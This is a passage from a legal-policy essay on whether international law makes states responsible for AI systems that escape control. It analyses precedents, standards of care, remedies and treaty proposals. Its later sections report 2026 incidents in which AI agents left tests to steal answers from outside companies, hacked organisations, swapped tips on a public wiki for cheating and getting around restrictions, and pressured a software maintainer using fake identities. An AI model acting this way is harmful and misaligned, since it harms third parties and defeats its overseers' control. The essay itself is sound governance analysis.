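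The privacy objection would be much stronger after an escape, because a government looking for copies of an agent on rented machines might have to search data centres and networks that thousands of innocent customers were using. The need to search would also be greatest then. This is another reason to do most of the monitoring before an escape, while a regulator still knows which computers the model is on.

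### Whether "unforeseeable" describes loss of control

The Partnership on AI's doubt about holding states responsible for unpredictable agents is only partly justified, because a system's exact behavior can be unpredictable even when the danger it poses is well known. Similarly, fire inspectors inspect buildings even though they don't know which one will burn next.

Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, made a similar argument in March 2026 about states that use AI in cyber operations. His example is Stuxnet, malware aimed at particular industrial control systems that spread well beyond them. A state that releases such a tool should expect it to spread, even if it can't predict where. Marques thinks only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation by an adversary, beyond what anyone could reasonably anticipate, might break the causal link.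 He was writing about a state's own operations, so for a private developer the question is instead what the state should have foreseen about the company.

National courts have long had to decide how precisely an accident must be foreseeable for someone to be liable for it. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and the explosion badly burned an eight-year-old boy. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of burns from a paraffin lamp was enough for liability, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

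A year later the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner*. A factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover reacted with the heat in a way nobody then knew about, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. The judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the employer was not liable.

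These cases do not bind international courts, but each side can use one. Those who think existing law covers loss of control would compare it to the lamp. Agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, so if a more capable agent breaks into a hospital's, the harm is of a kind governments already know about, even if the method is new. Researchers have also published dozens of loss-of-control scenarios, so it is difficult to call the general danger unforeseeable.

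Supporters of the gap view would compare the worst cases to the vat. No system has ever permanently escaped human control, and one that did might do so by means that nobody has described. A published scenario shows that somebody imagined an outcome, but not that a properly informed observer would have seen a real risk of it.

This is a good reply to a claim that the host state should have blocked the particular route by which a system escaped, but a poor one to a claim that the state never required an assessment. Assessments are meant to discover particular dangers, so a state that never required one can't excuse itself by saying that it did not know of those dangers. A state must require an assessment once it knows in general terms that this type of system might escape. It must do so even if the likelihood of escape is uncertain, because the ICJ treats precaution as a guide to the care that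 states owe.

A host state might also plead *force majeure*, a defence for unforeseen events beyond a state's control that make it materially impossible to comply. The plea would rarely succeed, because the state could still have supervised the developer before the system escaped, even if it could not control the system afterwards. The ILC's articles on state responsibility also deny this defence to a state that has assumed the risk of the event, and a government that knowingly licensed a dangerous project would have trouble showing that it had not assumed that risk.

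### What binds during development and what waits for damage

A host state's duties therefore begin at different times, so it can breach some of them well before others. The table holds only if the no-harm rule and the duties attached to it apply to AI at all.

| Duty | When it begins | When the state breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a risk of harm abroad and assess any significant risk | Before the project starts | When the project goes ahead without the check or assessment |
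| Notify and consult other states | When there is a significant risk and they need to help decide how to prevent it | When the state fails to notify or consult them, even without harm |
| Regulate and monitor the developer | When the state knows, or should know, of the risk | Probably when it fails to do so, on the 2025 opinion. Article 14(3) supports a later date. |
| Stop an escaped agent from attacking other states | When the state knows, or should know, of the attack | When the attack violates another state's rights and the state has not taken reasonable steps |
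| Compensate the victims | After a breach has caused damage | When the state refuses to pay what it owes |

The case that a state can breach a duty during development is strongest for the first two duties, which are mainly procedural. A government that never asked what its developers were building would breach them. But a government could commission an excellent assessment, learn that a model might well escape, consult its neighbours and approve the project anyway without breaching either. To accuse that government of a breach before the model escaped, other states would have to rely on the duty to regulate, which depends on the reading of the 2025 opinion that is still open to dispute.

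## Whether general duties can be made definite and enforced in time

Supporters of the coverage view argue that the no-harm rule applies to AI, that it covers damage done through computer networks, and that a host state breaches the rule as soon as it fails to regulate a dangerous developer. Even if they are right, officials in that state would need to know how much regulation is enough, and other governments would need a way to insist on it before a system escaped.

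### Four sources for a standard of care

A court deciding what a careful government would do about AI would look at the scientific evidence, the practice of responsible companies and the laws of comparable countries. Four documents could help it assess these.

| Document | Who must follow it | What it adds | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody | Evidence about risks and safeguards | None |
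| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Risk analysis, safeguards and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days if a model copies itself out of its developer's servers |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework and protection for whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
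| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework | 72 hours |

The Safety Report would be useful mainly as evidence of what governments had been told. It is less suited to the role that the reports of the UN's climate panel played in the ICJ's climate opinion. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute those summaries later, but they do not approve the Safety Report that way. The report also avoids recommending policies.

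The other three documents are closer to a standard of care. All three require a developer to write down how it will manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to a public authority. SB 53 includes among those risks a model evading its developer's control, if that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A well-resourced host state that required neither a written plan nor incident reports would have trouble calling itself careful, so the duty has at least a fairly definite minimum.

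None of the documents specifies how much risk is too much. Each leaves that decision largely to the developer, although the EU's AI Office can question it. New York's legislature voted to ban releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

Nuclear regulation gives an example of a definite limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for new reactors is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to the core, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, a summary of a treaty proposal by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit. At that limit, a hundred reactors would have about one such accident a century. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for losing control of an AI model, so a regulator could not apply such a limit even if governments agreed on one.

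### When domestic rules count as evidence

Domestic safety rules have occasionally become international law. In 1867 the American sailing ship *Berkshire* and the British steamer *Scotia* collided in the Atlantic. The *Berkshire* showed a white light instead of the coloured lights required by rules Britain had introduced in 1863. The US Supreme Court held in *The Scotia* (1871) that these rules had become part of the law of the sea because more than thirty seafaring nations had adopted them.

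AI rules have nothing like that support. The ILC concluded in 2018 that legislation can be evidence of customary law, but there is no sign that California's legislators had the necessary belief that international law required SB 53.

However, a claimant wouldn't have to prove that SB 53 had become custom. If states already owe due diligence, domestic laws are useful evidence of what a government can reasonably do. The United States could not easily tell the Dutch government that incident reporting is impractical when California already requires it. Under the law of state responsibility, California's acts count as acts of the United States.

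American lawyers could reply that the federal government does not endorse such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. This is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 expresses an American view of international law, but it does not show that SB 53's requirements are impractical. If the task force succeeded, the United States would lose some of its best evidence that it was taking reasonable care.

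### Care when nobody knows how to make a system safe

A more basic problem for the standard of care is that developers may have no reliable way to control advanced models. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risks of AI that helps to build its successors. The institute reported "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). It also found no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. It said today's methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

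A host state could use this letter in its defence. Due diligence is about effort, so a government that required every known precaution would seem to have complied, even if the precautions were inadequate.

The English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951) suggests a different answer. A batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground and injured a woman standing in the road. The House of Lords held that the club was not liable, because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. But Lord Reid added that the difficulty of taking precautions was no excuse, and that if a club couldn't play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, it shouldn't play there at all.

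By that reasoning, reasonable care over the most dangerous AI systems might mean refusing permission to build them until somebody knows how to control them. The ILC's articles on prevention let a state refuse permission but don't specify when it must. Governments would probably disagree most about when to refuse, and none of the four documents would settle that.

### What a wronged state can claim

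Under the ILC's articles on state responsibility, a state that breaks international law must stop and, where circumstances require, give assurances that it will not repeat the breach. It must also make full reparation for any injury. To end the breach, a host state that had failed to supervise an AI developer would have to start supervising it, but might not have to close the project.

Reparation can fall far short of what a state claims. In a dispute over the San Juan river, Costa Rica sued Nicaragua in 2010 for sending troops onto Costa Rican territory and digging channels through a protected wetland. The ICJ ruled for Costa Rica in 2015 and fixed compensation in 2018. Costa Rica had claimed about $6.7 million but received $378,890.59, because the Court awarded compensation only for losses that it could value and trace to Nicaragua's conduct. If an AI agent paralysed a country's ports,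 that country would have to trace its losses to the host state's lack of supervision, which is likely to be harder than tracing damage in a wetland to the state that dug channels through it.

If no harm has occurred, the only remedy may be a declaration that the state breached its duty. In the case about Costa Rica's riverside road, the International Court of Justice treated such a declaration as sufficient. The duties that a state can most clearly breach before an AI escapes may therefore carry little penalty.

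Walton's *Duties Owed* (2017) proposes a way around some of the difficulties of proof. It starts from the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. The attack destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers but seemed to break no rule of traditional international law. Walton argues that a state that causes serious cross-border harm, physical or economic, should owe compensation even if no one proves that it broke any other rule.

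Applied to AI, this would spare the victim a long argument about what reasonable care required. But Walton was writing about state-sponsored attacks. To cover a private developer's accident, governments would also have to agree to pay for accidents they had tried to prevent. They agreed to this for satellites but have rarely done so since. The ILC's 2006 principles on compensation for hazardous activities put the cost primarily on the operator.

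### Acting without a court

A wronged state may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that are allowed in order to make another state comply with the law. For example, India might suspend a trade concession it owed the United States until Washington began supervising a developer whose agents had attacked Indian hospitals. India would normally first have to demand compliance and offer to negotiate. The measure would have to be proportionate and could not involve force.

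A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has broken the law. A government that took them before an AI escaped, mistakenly believing that a failure to regulate was already a breach, would itself be breaking the law. Countermeasures also favour powerful countries, since a small state may have nothing to suspend that the United States or China would miss.

The defence of *necessity* might be more useful in an emergency, because it doesn't require anyone to have broken the law first. It excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, and the ILC later used the incident to illustrate necessity.

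A government might similarly want to disable foreign servers on which an escaped AI agent was running. The comparison is imperfect, because the *Torrey Canyon* was an abandoned wreck, while the servers would be inside another country and probably in use by other customers. Mistakes are also likely. After the Sony attack, part of North Korea's internet went offline, and Walton notes that it was unclear who was responsible. Walton expects this kind of retaliation to escalate if the law doesn't restrain it.

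### Courts that need consent

The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both governments have agreed to its jurisdiction. About 75 states have accepted it in advance for most disputes, but the United States and China are not among them. The United States accepted it in 1946 but withdrew its acceptance after Nicaragua sued over American support for the contra rebels. After the government in Beijing took over China's seat at the UN, it did not recognise the previous government's acceptance.

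A treaty may still give the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes about that treaty. A 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and the Netherlands does, for example, but it mainly concerns trade, investment and the treatment of each other's citizens and companies, so it would be hard to bring a dispute about an AI escape under it.

Only states can bring cases to the ICJ, so a port operator in Rotterdam would have to persuade the Dutch government to take up its claim. Before any harm occurs, it is unclear which government could sue, because nobody knows whose port would be affected. The 2025 climate opinion avoided that difficulty by treating the main climate duties as owed to all states, but courts may not extend this to AI.

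In an urgent case, the ICJ can order *provisional measures*, which are instructions to protect a party's rights until judgment. These would be the most valuable remedy before an AI escaped. Two cases show how far they can help.

In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific. The Court ordered France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on their territory until it decided the case. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, ignored the order, and carried out further tests that summer and the next. It then announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and the Court dismissed the case because it no longer had a purpose. This is probably the closest precedent for a court order halting a dangerous technology before the harm is proven.

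Germany went to the International Court of Justice on 2 March 1999 to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to consular help. The Court ordered a stay the next day, but Arizona executed him that same day. Two years later, the Court held that its order had been binding. The *LaGrand* case shows that the Court can act within a day, but that speed is not enough if the government concerned does not comply.

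If a state ignores an ICJ judgment, the winner can ask the UN Security Council to enforce it. Nicaragua did so in 1986, after winning its case against the United States, and the United States vetoed the resolution. China could also veto such a resolution.

### The speed of law and the speed of AI

| Proceeding | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in *LaGrand* | March 1999 | March 1999 | 1 day |
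| Advisory opinion on climate change | March 2023 | July 2025 | 2 years and 4 months |
| *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, to compensation | November 2010 | February 2018 | Over 7 years |
| *Congo v. Uganda*, to compensation for war damage | June 1999 | February 2022 | Over 22 years |

OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the UN General Assembly requested the climate opinion. In the week the judges delivered the opinion, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A request about AI in early 2023 would have described systems that were obsolete by the time the judges answered.

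The British minister Liz Kendall said in her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight. If that rate held for the 28 months that the climate opinion took, capabilities would double seven times, a 128-fold increase. At the slower rate, they would increase about 11-fold. "Capabilities" is too loose a term to take these figures literally, but even at the slower rate, a standard based on the facts at the start of a case could be badly out of date by the end.

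Defenders of the coverage view can reasonably reply that governments follow most international law without a judge ordering them to, because they want others to follow it too and their own lawyers tell them what it requires. A ruling on the general duty would also last longer than one about a particular model. If the ICJ had ruled in 2025 that states must assess the risks of the AI systems they host, that ruling would still apply to the systems of 2026. But this argument assumes governments will have time to learn from a ruling. That is plausible for deviation and perhaps for bounded loss of control, but not for strict loss of control.

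### What a treaty would add

The Existential Risk Observatory's summary proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could build models using more than a set amount of computing power only under close supervision. National AI safety institutes would set that threshold and revise it as they learned more. They would test models periodically during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause development.

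The proposal also includes ways to detect cheating. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Governments could monitor AI chip sales and look for undeclared data centres by their electricity use. Inspectors, possibly from an international body, could make routine visits or demand access to a suspicious site.

General international law has no equivalent to most of this. The no-harm rule sets no computing threshold and gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a data centre. A treaty would also specify in advance who can order a pause, which due diligence leaves open.

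Supporters of the coverage view can reply that a treaty also depends on consent and compliance. According to the Observatory's summary, the treaty would need the United States and China to be effective, and it would leave enforcement, including any pause, to the member states. If Washington was willing to breach the no-harm rule by refusing to restrain a developer, it might breach a treaty in the same way. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that monitoring could expose military or commercial secrets, and that governments or their AI agents might exploit loopholes in the text.

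The Chemical Weapons Convention provides evidence for both sides. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles under international inspection, which no customary rule could have arranged. But Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. The convention also lets a member demand a "challenge" inspection of almost any site in another member's territory at short notice, but no member has ever demanded one.

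The reply about consent is therefore correct but incomplete. A government joins a treaty once, usually in calm conditions, and can agree then to inspections and a court's jurisdiction. Without a treaty, other states have to seek its consent again during each dispute, when it has most reason to refuse. A government can withdraw from a treaty, but it normally has to give notice, which warns other states.

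Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that either approach would work. International rules leave enforcement to states, while large technology companies often have more money and expertise than the countries where they operate. Figueroa concludes that the enforcement of international AI governance is "mostly aspirational". This argument is persuasive for a poor country trying to supervise a foreign company's chatbot. It is less persuasive for loss of control, because the leading developers are based mainly in the United States and China, which have the means to supervise them but may not be willing to.

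*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. This could help governments trust each other's use of AI. But it would do little about loss of control, because an agent that reliably refused forbidden actions would already be under a good deal of control. The proposal also does not cover agents that private companies deploy.

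### What governments asked for in 2026

Recent diplomacy gives some indication of what governments themselves think is missing. Burnham called on 30 November for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to negotiate in 2027 as president of the G20, a group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
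- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

All but the last of these resemble the supervision, notification and monitoring that general law already requires, according to the coverage view. Burnham presented them as something for nations to agree on and did not claim they were existing duties. That fits Britain's position in 2021 that there was too little state practice to support a specific duty of due diligence in cyberspace. But a politician's silence about customary law is weak evidence, since prime ministers seldom mention it even when they rely on it.

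The announcement does not mention a court, compensation or international inspectors, and G20 agreements are not normally binding. Its most useful legal effect may come from its promise that the AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The ICJ accepts non-binding standards as a guide to due diligence, so a claimant could eventually cite them even if the Compact failed.

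Britain also plans to seek international agreement before passing an AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes sense on the gap view but is harder to reconcile with the coverage view. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain is a host state, and an existing duty of care would bind it before any G20 agreement. In the meantime, a cybersecurity bill before Parliament would cover data centres and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

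Timing is a further difficulty. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham thinks self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

After a summit in September 2026, those two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The channel resembles the ILC's duty to warn other states in an emergency. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the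 other.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later announced that the two leaders had agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. An agreement on military decisions would not cover a commercial model that escaped from a company.

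The channel for AI incidents resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline agreement did not require either government to report accidents. They added that duty in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar promise for AI could be short, though it would have to define which escapes must be reported. It would give both governments a specific duty to warn each other even if they never agreed on what general international law already requires.

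## The AI agent escapes of 2026 as a test of the rules

By late 2026, a government drafting a duty to report AI escapes had several real cases to work from. Three American developers and a British government institute had disclosed that AI agents in their tests had attacked organisations unconnected with those tests. Outside researchers had found OpenAI agents posting on websites without permission. A lawyer can use the same cases to test the duty of care that, on the coverage view, states already owe.

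### What the agents did

Hugging Face, an American company, runs a platform for AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on four other online services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble.

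Outsiders discovered the next OpenAI case in late August, when Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of stray AI agents. The pair found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Starting in May, the agents had used the site as a message board to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator started deleting their pages in June, the agents created backups.

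These agents were working on a web research test and had internet access, supposedly under controls, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). They had therefore not escaped from a sealed environment. The researchers think OpenAI allowed the agents to read websites but not to post. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged the wiki case but none of the others researchers have attributed to its agents.

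OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. Because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In the most serious case, Claude obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Meta also disclosed that its agents had hacked companies after mistakenly receiving internet access, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

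The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

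Whether people lost control of these systems depends on the definition. Thomas Regnier, an EU spokesperson, said the wiki case was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost", according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But people seem to have stopped the agents fairly easily once they noticed them. AISI, for example, ended all its test runs within an hour of the first alert. The wiki is the hardest case, because its moderator could not keep the agents out, although OpenAI apparently could. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI.

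If loss of control requires that people cannot readily regain control, these incidents don't qualify. They are closer to what Stix and colleagues call deviation. But the no-harm rule depends only on the risk of harm abroad and the care the host state took, not on which label fits.

### Whether the harm crossed a border

The Hugging Face breach did the most damage of these incidents, but it may be the weakest case under international law. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and the United States owes the duty of prevention to other countries. If the break-in by OpenAI's agents harmed only Hugging Face, it is a matter for American law.

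However, a company's nationality does not settle the question, because the ILC's articles on prevention apply based on where the harm occurs. Harm to an American company's servers in Ireland, for example, occurs in Ireland. OpenAI did not say where the four other services were. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since asked both developers whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU.

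The wiki case almost certainly crossed a border, but which one is less clear. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that Helmut Leitner, who provides the site's hosting space and software, lives in Austria. Press reports call the site German. Either country might be the injured state, depending on where the operator and the servers are. Investigators also found traces of the agents on the personal websites of two Polish technology workers and on a service run by the University of Toronto.

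Anthropic did not name the three organisations or say where they were, so outsiders cannot tell whether a foreign state has a claim. The British test targeted a project on GitHub, an American platform, so it probably crossed a border, whatever the maintainer's nationality.

### Whether the harm was significant

If Hugging Face had been a foreign company, the breach could well have counted as significant harm. The models reached its production database, and OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". A claimant would still have to persuade a court that the no-harm rule covers damage to data.

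The wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up after the agents. That is detectable harm, but few governments would call it significant. Satter and Seetharaman describe the agents' use of the sites as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam. Von Arx's group counted 23 further sites with credible traces of the agents. Reuters could not verify every claim, but even if all of them are right, they mostly amount to more spam.

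The Corfu Channel principle has no separate threshold of harm, but it does require an act contrary to another state's rights. Ordinary edits to the wiki probably don't meet that requirement, because the site invites strangers to edit it. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the website itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, called this attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed. A government that shares France's strict view of sovereignty in cyberspace could argue that these attempts violated its sovereignty, even though the target was a hobby site.

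Two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them in late July. They may still have been harmed, since stolen credentials are useful to an intruder as long as nobody knows they were stolen. But a government would find it hard to put a value on any loss.

AISI's agents caused no known harm, so Britain cannot have breached the no-harm rule if a breach requires harm. The near miss still matters if ignoring a serious risk is itself a breach, because AISI admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

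### What the host states knew

OpenAI had warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's. OpenAI's account mentions a software vendor, outside advisers and the owners of the affected services, but no government. To show that the United States should have known of the risk, a claimant would have to rely on what experts were saying before July.

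*How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, as saying that an event like this breach had been "anticipated", partly because of AISI's earlier tests. But Nguyen was speaking after the breach, and he had expected the first such event to come from a criminal group, not from a leading developer's own test. His account supports the claim that the general danger was known, but it doesn't show that anyone had told Washington to look at this sort of testing.

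Britain would have more trouble pleading ignorance. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, notes, so government staff had chosen the settings themselves. The timing is also awkward:

- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test.
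- On 23 July, Anthropic found possible intrusions by its own models and stopped all such tests.
- On 25 July, AISI's agents began attacking real people and organisations.

Anthropic did not publish its findings until 30 July, so AISI may not have known about them. Four days was also little time to redesign a testing programme, and OpenAI's case was different, because its models had escaped onto the internet, whereas AISI had given its agents access. Still, the institute had public warning that models of this kind might attack outsiders to pass a test. By its own account, it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

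### What care they took

The United States had few federal AI safeguards in place before July. The International Bar Association's article says the Trump administration largely dismantled the previous government's safeguards in 2025 and treated them as barriers to innovation. The United States could point instead to California's SB 53, but that law doesn't require anyone to get permission before running a dangerous test.

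The developers' own statements make it difficult for American lawyers to argue that nobody knew which precautions to require. Anthropic acknowledged that checking for internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. It has since built a tool that automatically blocks apparent escape attempts, and OpenAI has promised to isolate its test environments better. If companies can add these precautions within weeks, a regulator could have required them earlier.

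Britain took better care after its incident than before it. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise in real time, and a general security alert exposed the problem. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, told GitHub, contacted others affected and published a detailed report. If the attack had succeeded, a claimant could have quoted that report at length, so Britain's openness could have weakened its own defence.

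A claim against Britain would also be simpler because a state body ran the agents. The claimant would not have to prove that Britain had failed to supervise a private company, although lawyers could dispute whether an agent's unauthorized acts count as acts of the state.

On these facts, no government has a strong claim. The most damaging incident has no obvious foreign victim, and the wiki incident, which does have one, caused little harm.

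### A hypothetical: hospitals in three countries

Suppose that in 2027 an American developer tests a new model's hacking skills, and the test goes wrong the same way OpenAI's did, after similar warning signs. This time the model looks for the test answers in the systems of a company that supplies software to hospitals in Germany, Canada and Thailand. It corrupts patient records and scheduling systems. For four days the hospitals turn ambulances away, and some patients die.

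| Question | Hugging Face breach | Hospital hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harm cross a border? | Not clearly | Yes, three |
| Was it significant? | Probably, if damage to data counts | Yes |
| What did the United States know? | At most, that such a thing might happen | That it had happened, more than once |
| What care did it take? | Few federal requirements | The same, unless it had changed its rules |
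| Who could complain? | No obvious foreign state | Germany, Canada and Thailand |

The first two answers change because the model happened to look for its own answers in a different place. How carefully the United States supervised the developer does not affect them. The failure to regulate is the same in both columns, which is a practical argument for letting states complain about it before anyone is hurt.

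Even if people died, the ILC's articles might not apply, because the harm would come from the agent's instructions. But the three governments could rely on customary law directly. They could also invoke the Corfu Channel principle, because many lawyers think that interfering with a state's "inherently governmental functions" violates its sovereignty, and an essay in Just Security lists healthcare among those functions. The principle would require the United States to act once it knew, or should have known, of the attack. If the developer noticed on the fourth day and shut the model down within an hour, American officials might have had no chance to act.

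The right to life would now apply too, although the United States denies that its duty under this right extends to people in foreign hospitals. It would probably also repeat its doubts about a general duty of care in cyberspace. None of the three governments could take the United States to the ICJ without its consent.

If AISI had run the test, the answers would change again. Britain accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance for many disputes, so Germany, which has also accepted it, could probably sue on behalf of its patients after giving six months' notice. Canada could not, because Britain excludes disputes with Commonwealth members. Thailand could not either, because its own acceptance expired in 1960.

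Even this disaster might not count as loss of control. If the developer could stop the model as soon as the developer noticed the problem, people would have regained control readily, even though patients had already died. The duty of prevention would still apply, but a treaty limited to loss of control might not cover such an accident.

### Whether governments are now on notice

In the hypothetical, the claim against the United States is stronger than it would have been before July 2026, because governments learned from the disclosures what to look for. OpenAI wrote that it expects incidents like the Hugging Face breach "to become more commonplace". AISI, a government body, warned that the behaviour it had seen could become more common as models improve. Nguyen expected further consequential cases within months.

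The warnings are also fairly specific. They identify a small number of companies and one activity, testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off. A regulator could ask about these tests by letter. If a government now let them continue without asking how the developer contained them, its position would be closer to Albania's in *Corfu Channel* than to that of a state with a vague idea that AI sometimes fails.

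The agents on DseWiki were answering research questions, so their behavior is harder to dismiss as a hazard of teaching models to hack, which is how developers could describe the other incidents. A careful government should therefore also ask about ordinary agents that have internet access. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both the wiki report and AI 2027, a well-known forecast of AI development, told Axios that he had not expected such "egregious misaligned behavior" this soon. If a forecaster known for alarming predictions was surprised, a government could plausibly say that it was too, but only until September.

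Countries that host no leading developer also received the warning. On 31 July, ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber-emergency team, relayed OpenAI's account in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In the hypothetical, American lawyers could argue that Thai hospitals had been told to improve their defences. Failing to do so might reduce the compensation owed, but would hardly excuse the state where the attack began.

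The disclosures give states much less notice of strict loss of control. Anthropic reported that its models had not copied themselves out or deliberately tried to escape, and that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. AISI's agents did not try to break into AISI's internal systems. The incidents show that agents will attack strangers to finish a task, but not that they will resist every attempt to stop them, so a state could still argue that it had no reason to foresee such resistance.

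### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has been the most active public authority, acting under EU law. It does not need to show that the United States broke any rule, because the AI Act applies directly to companies that supply their models in the EU.

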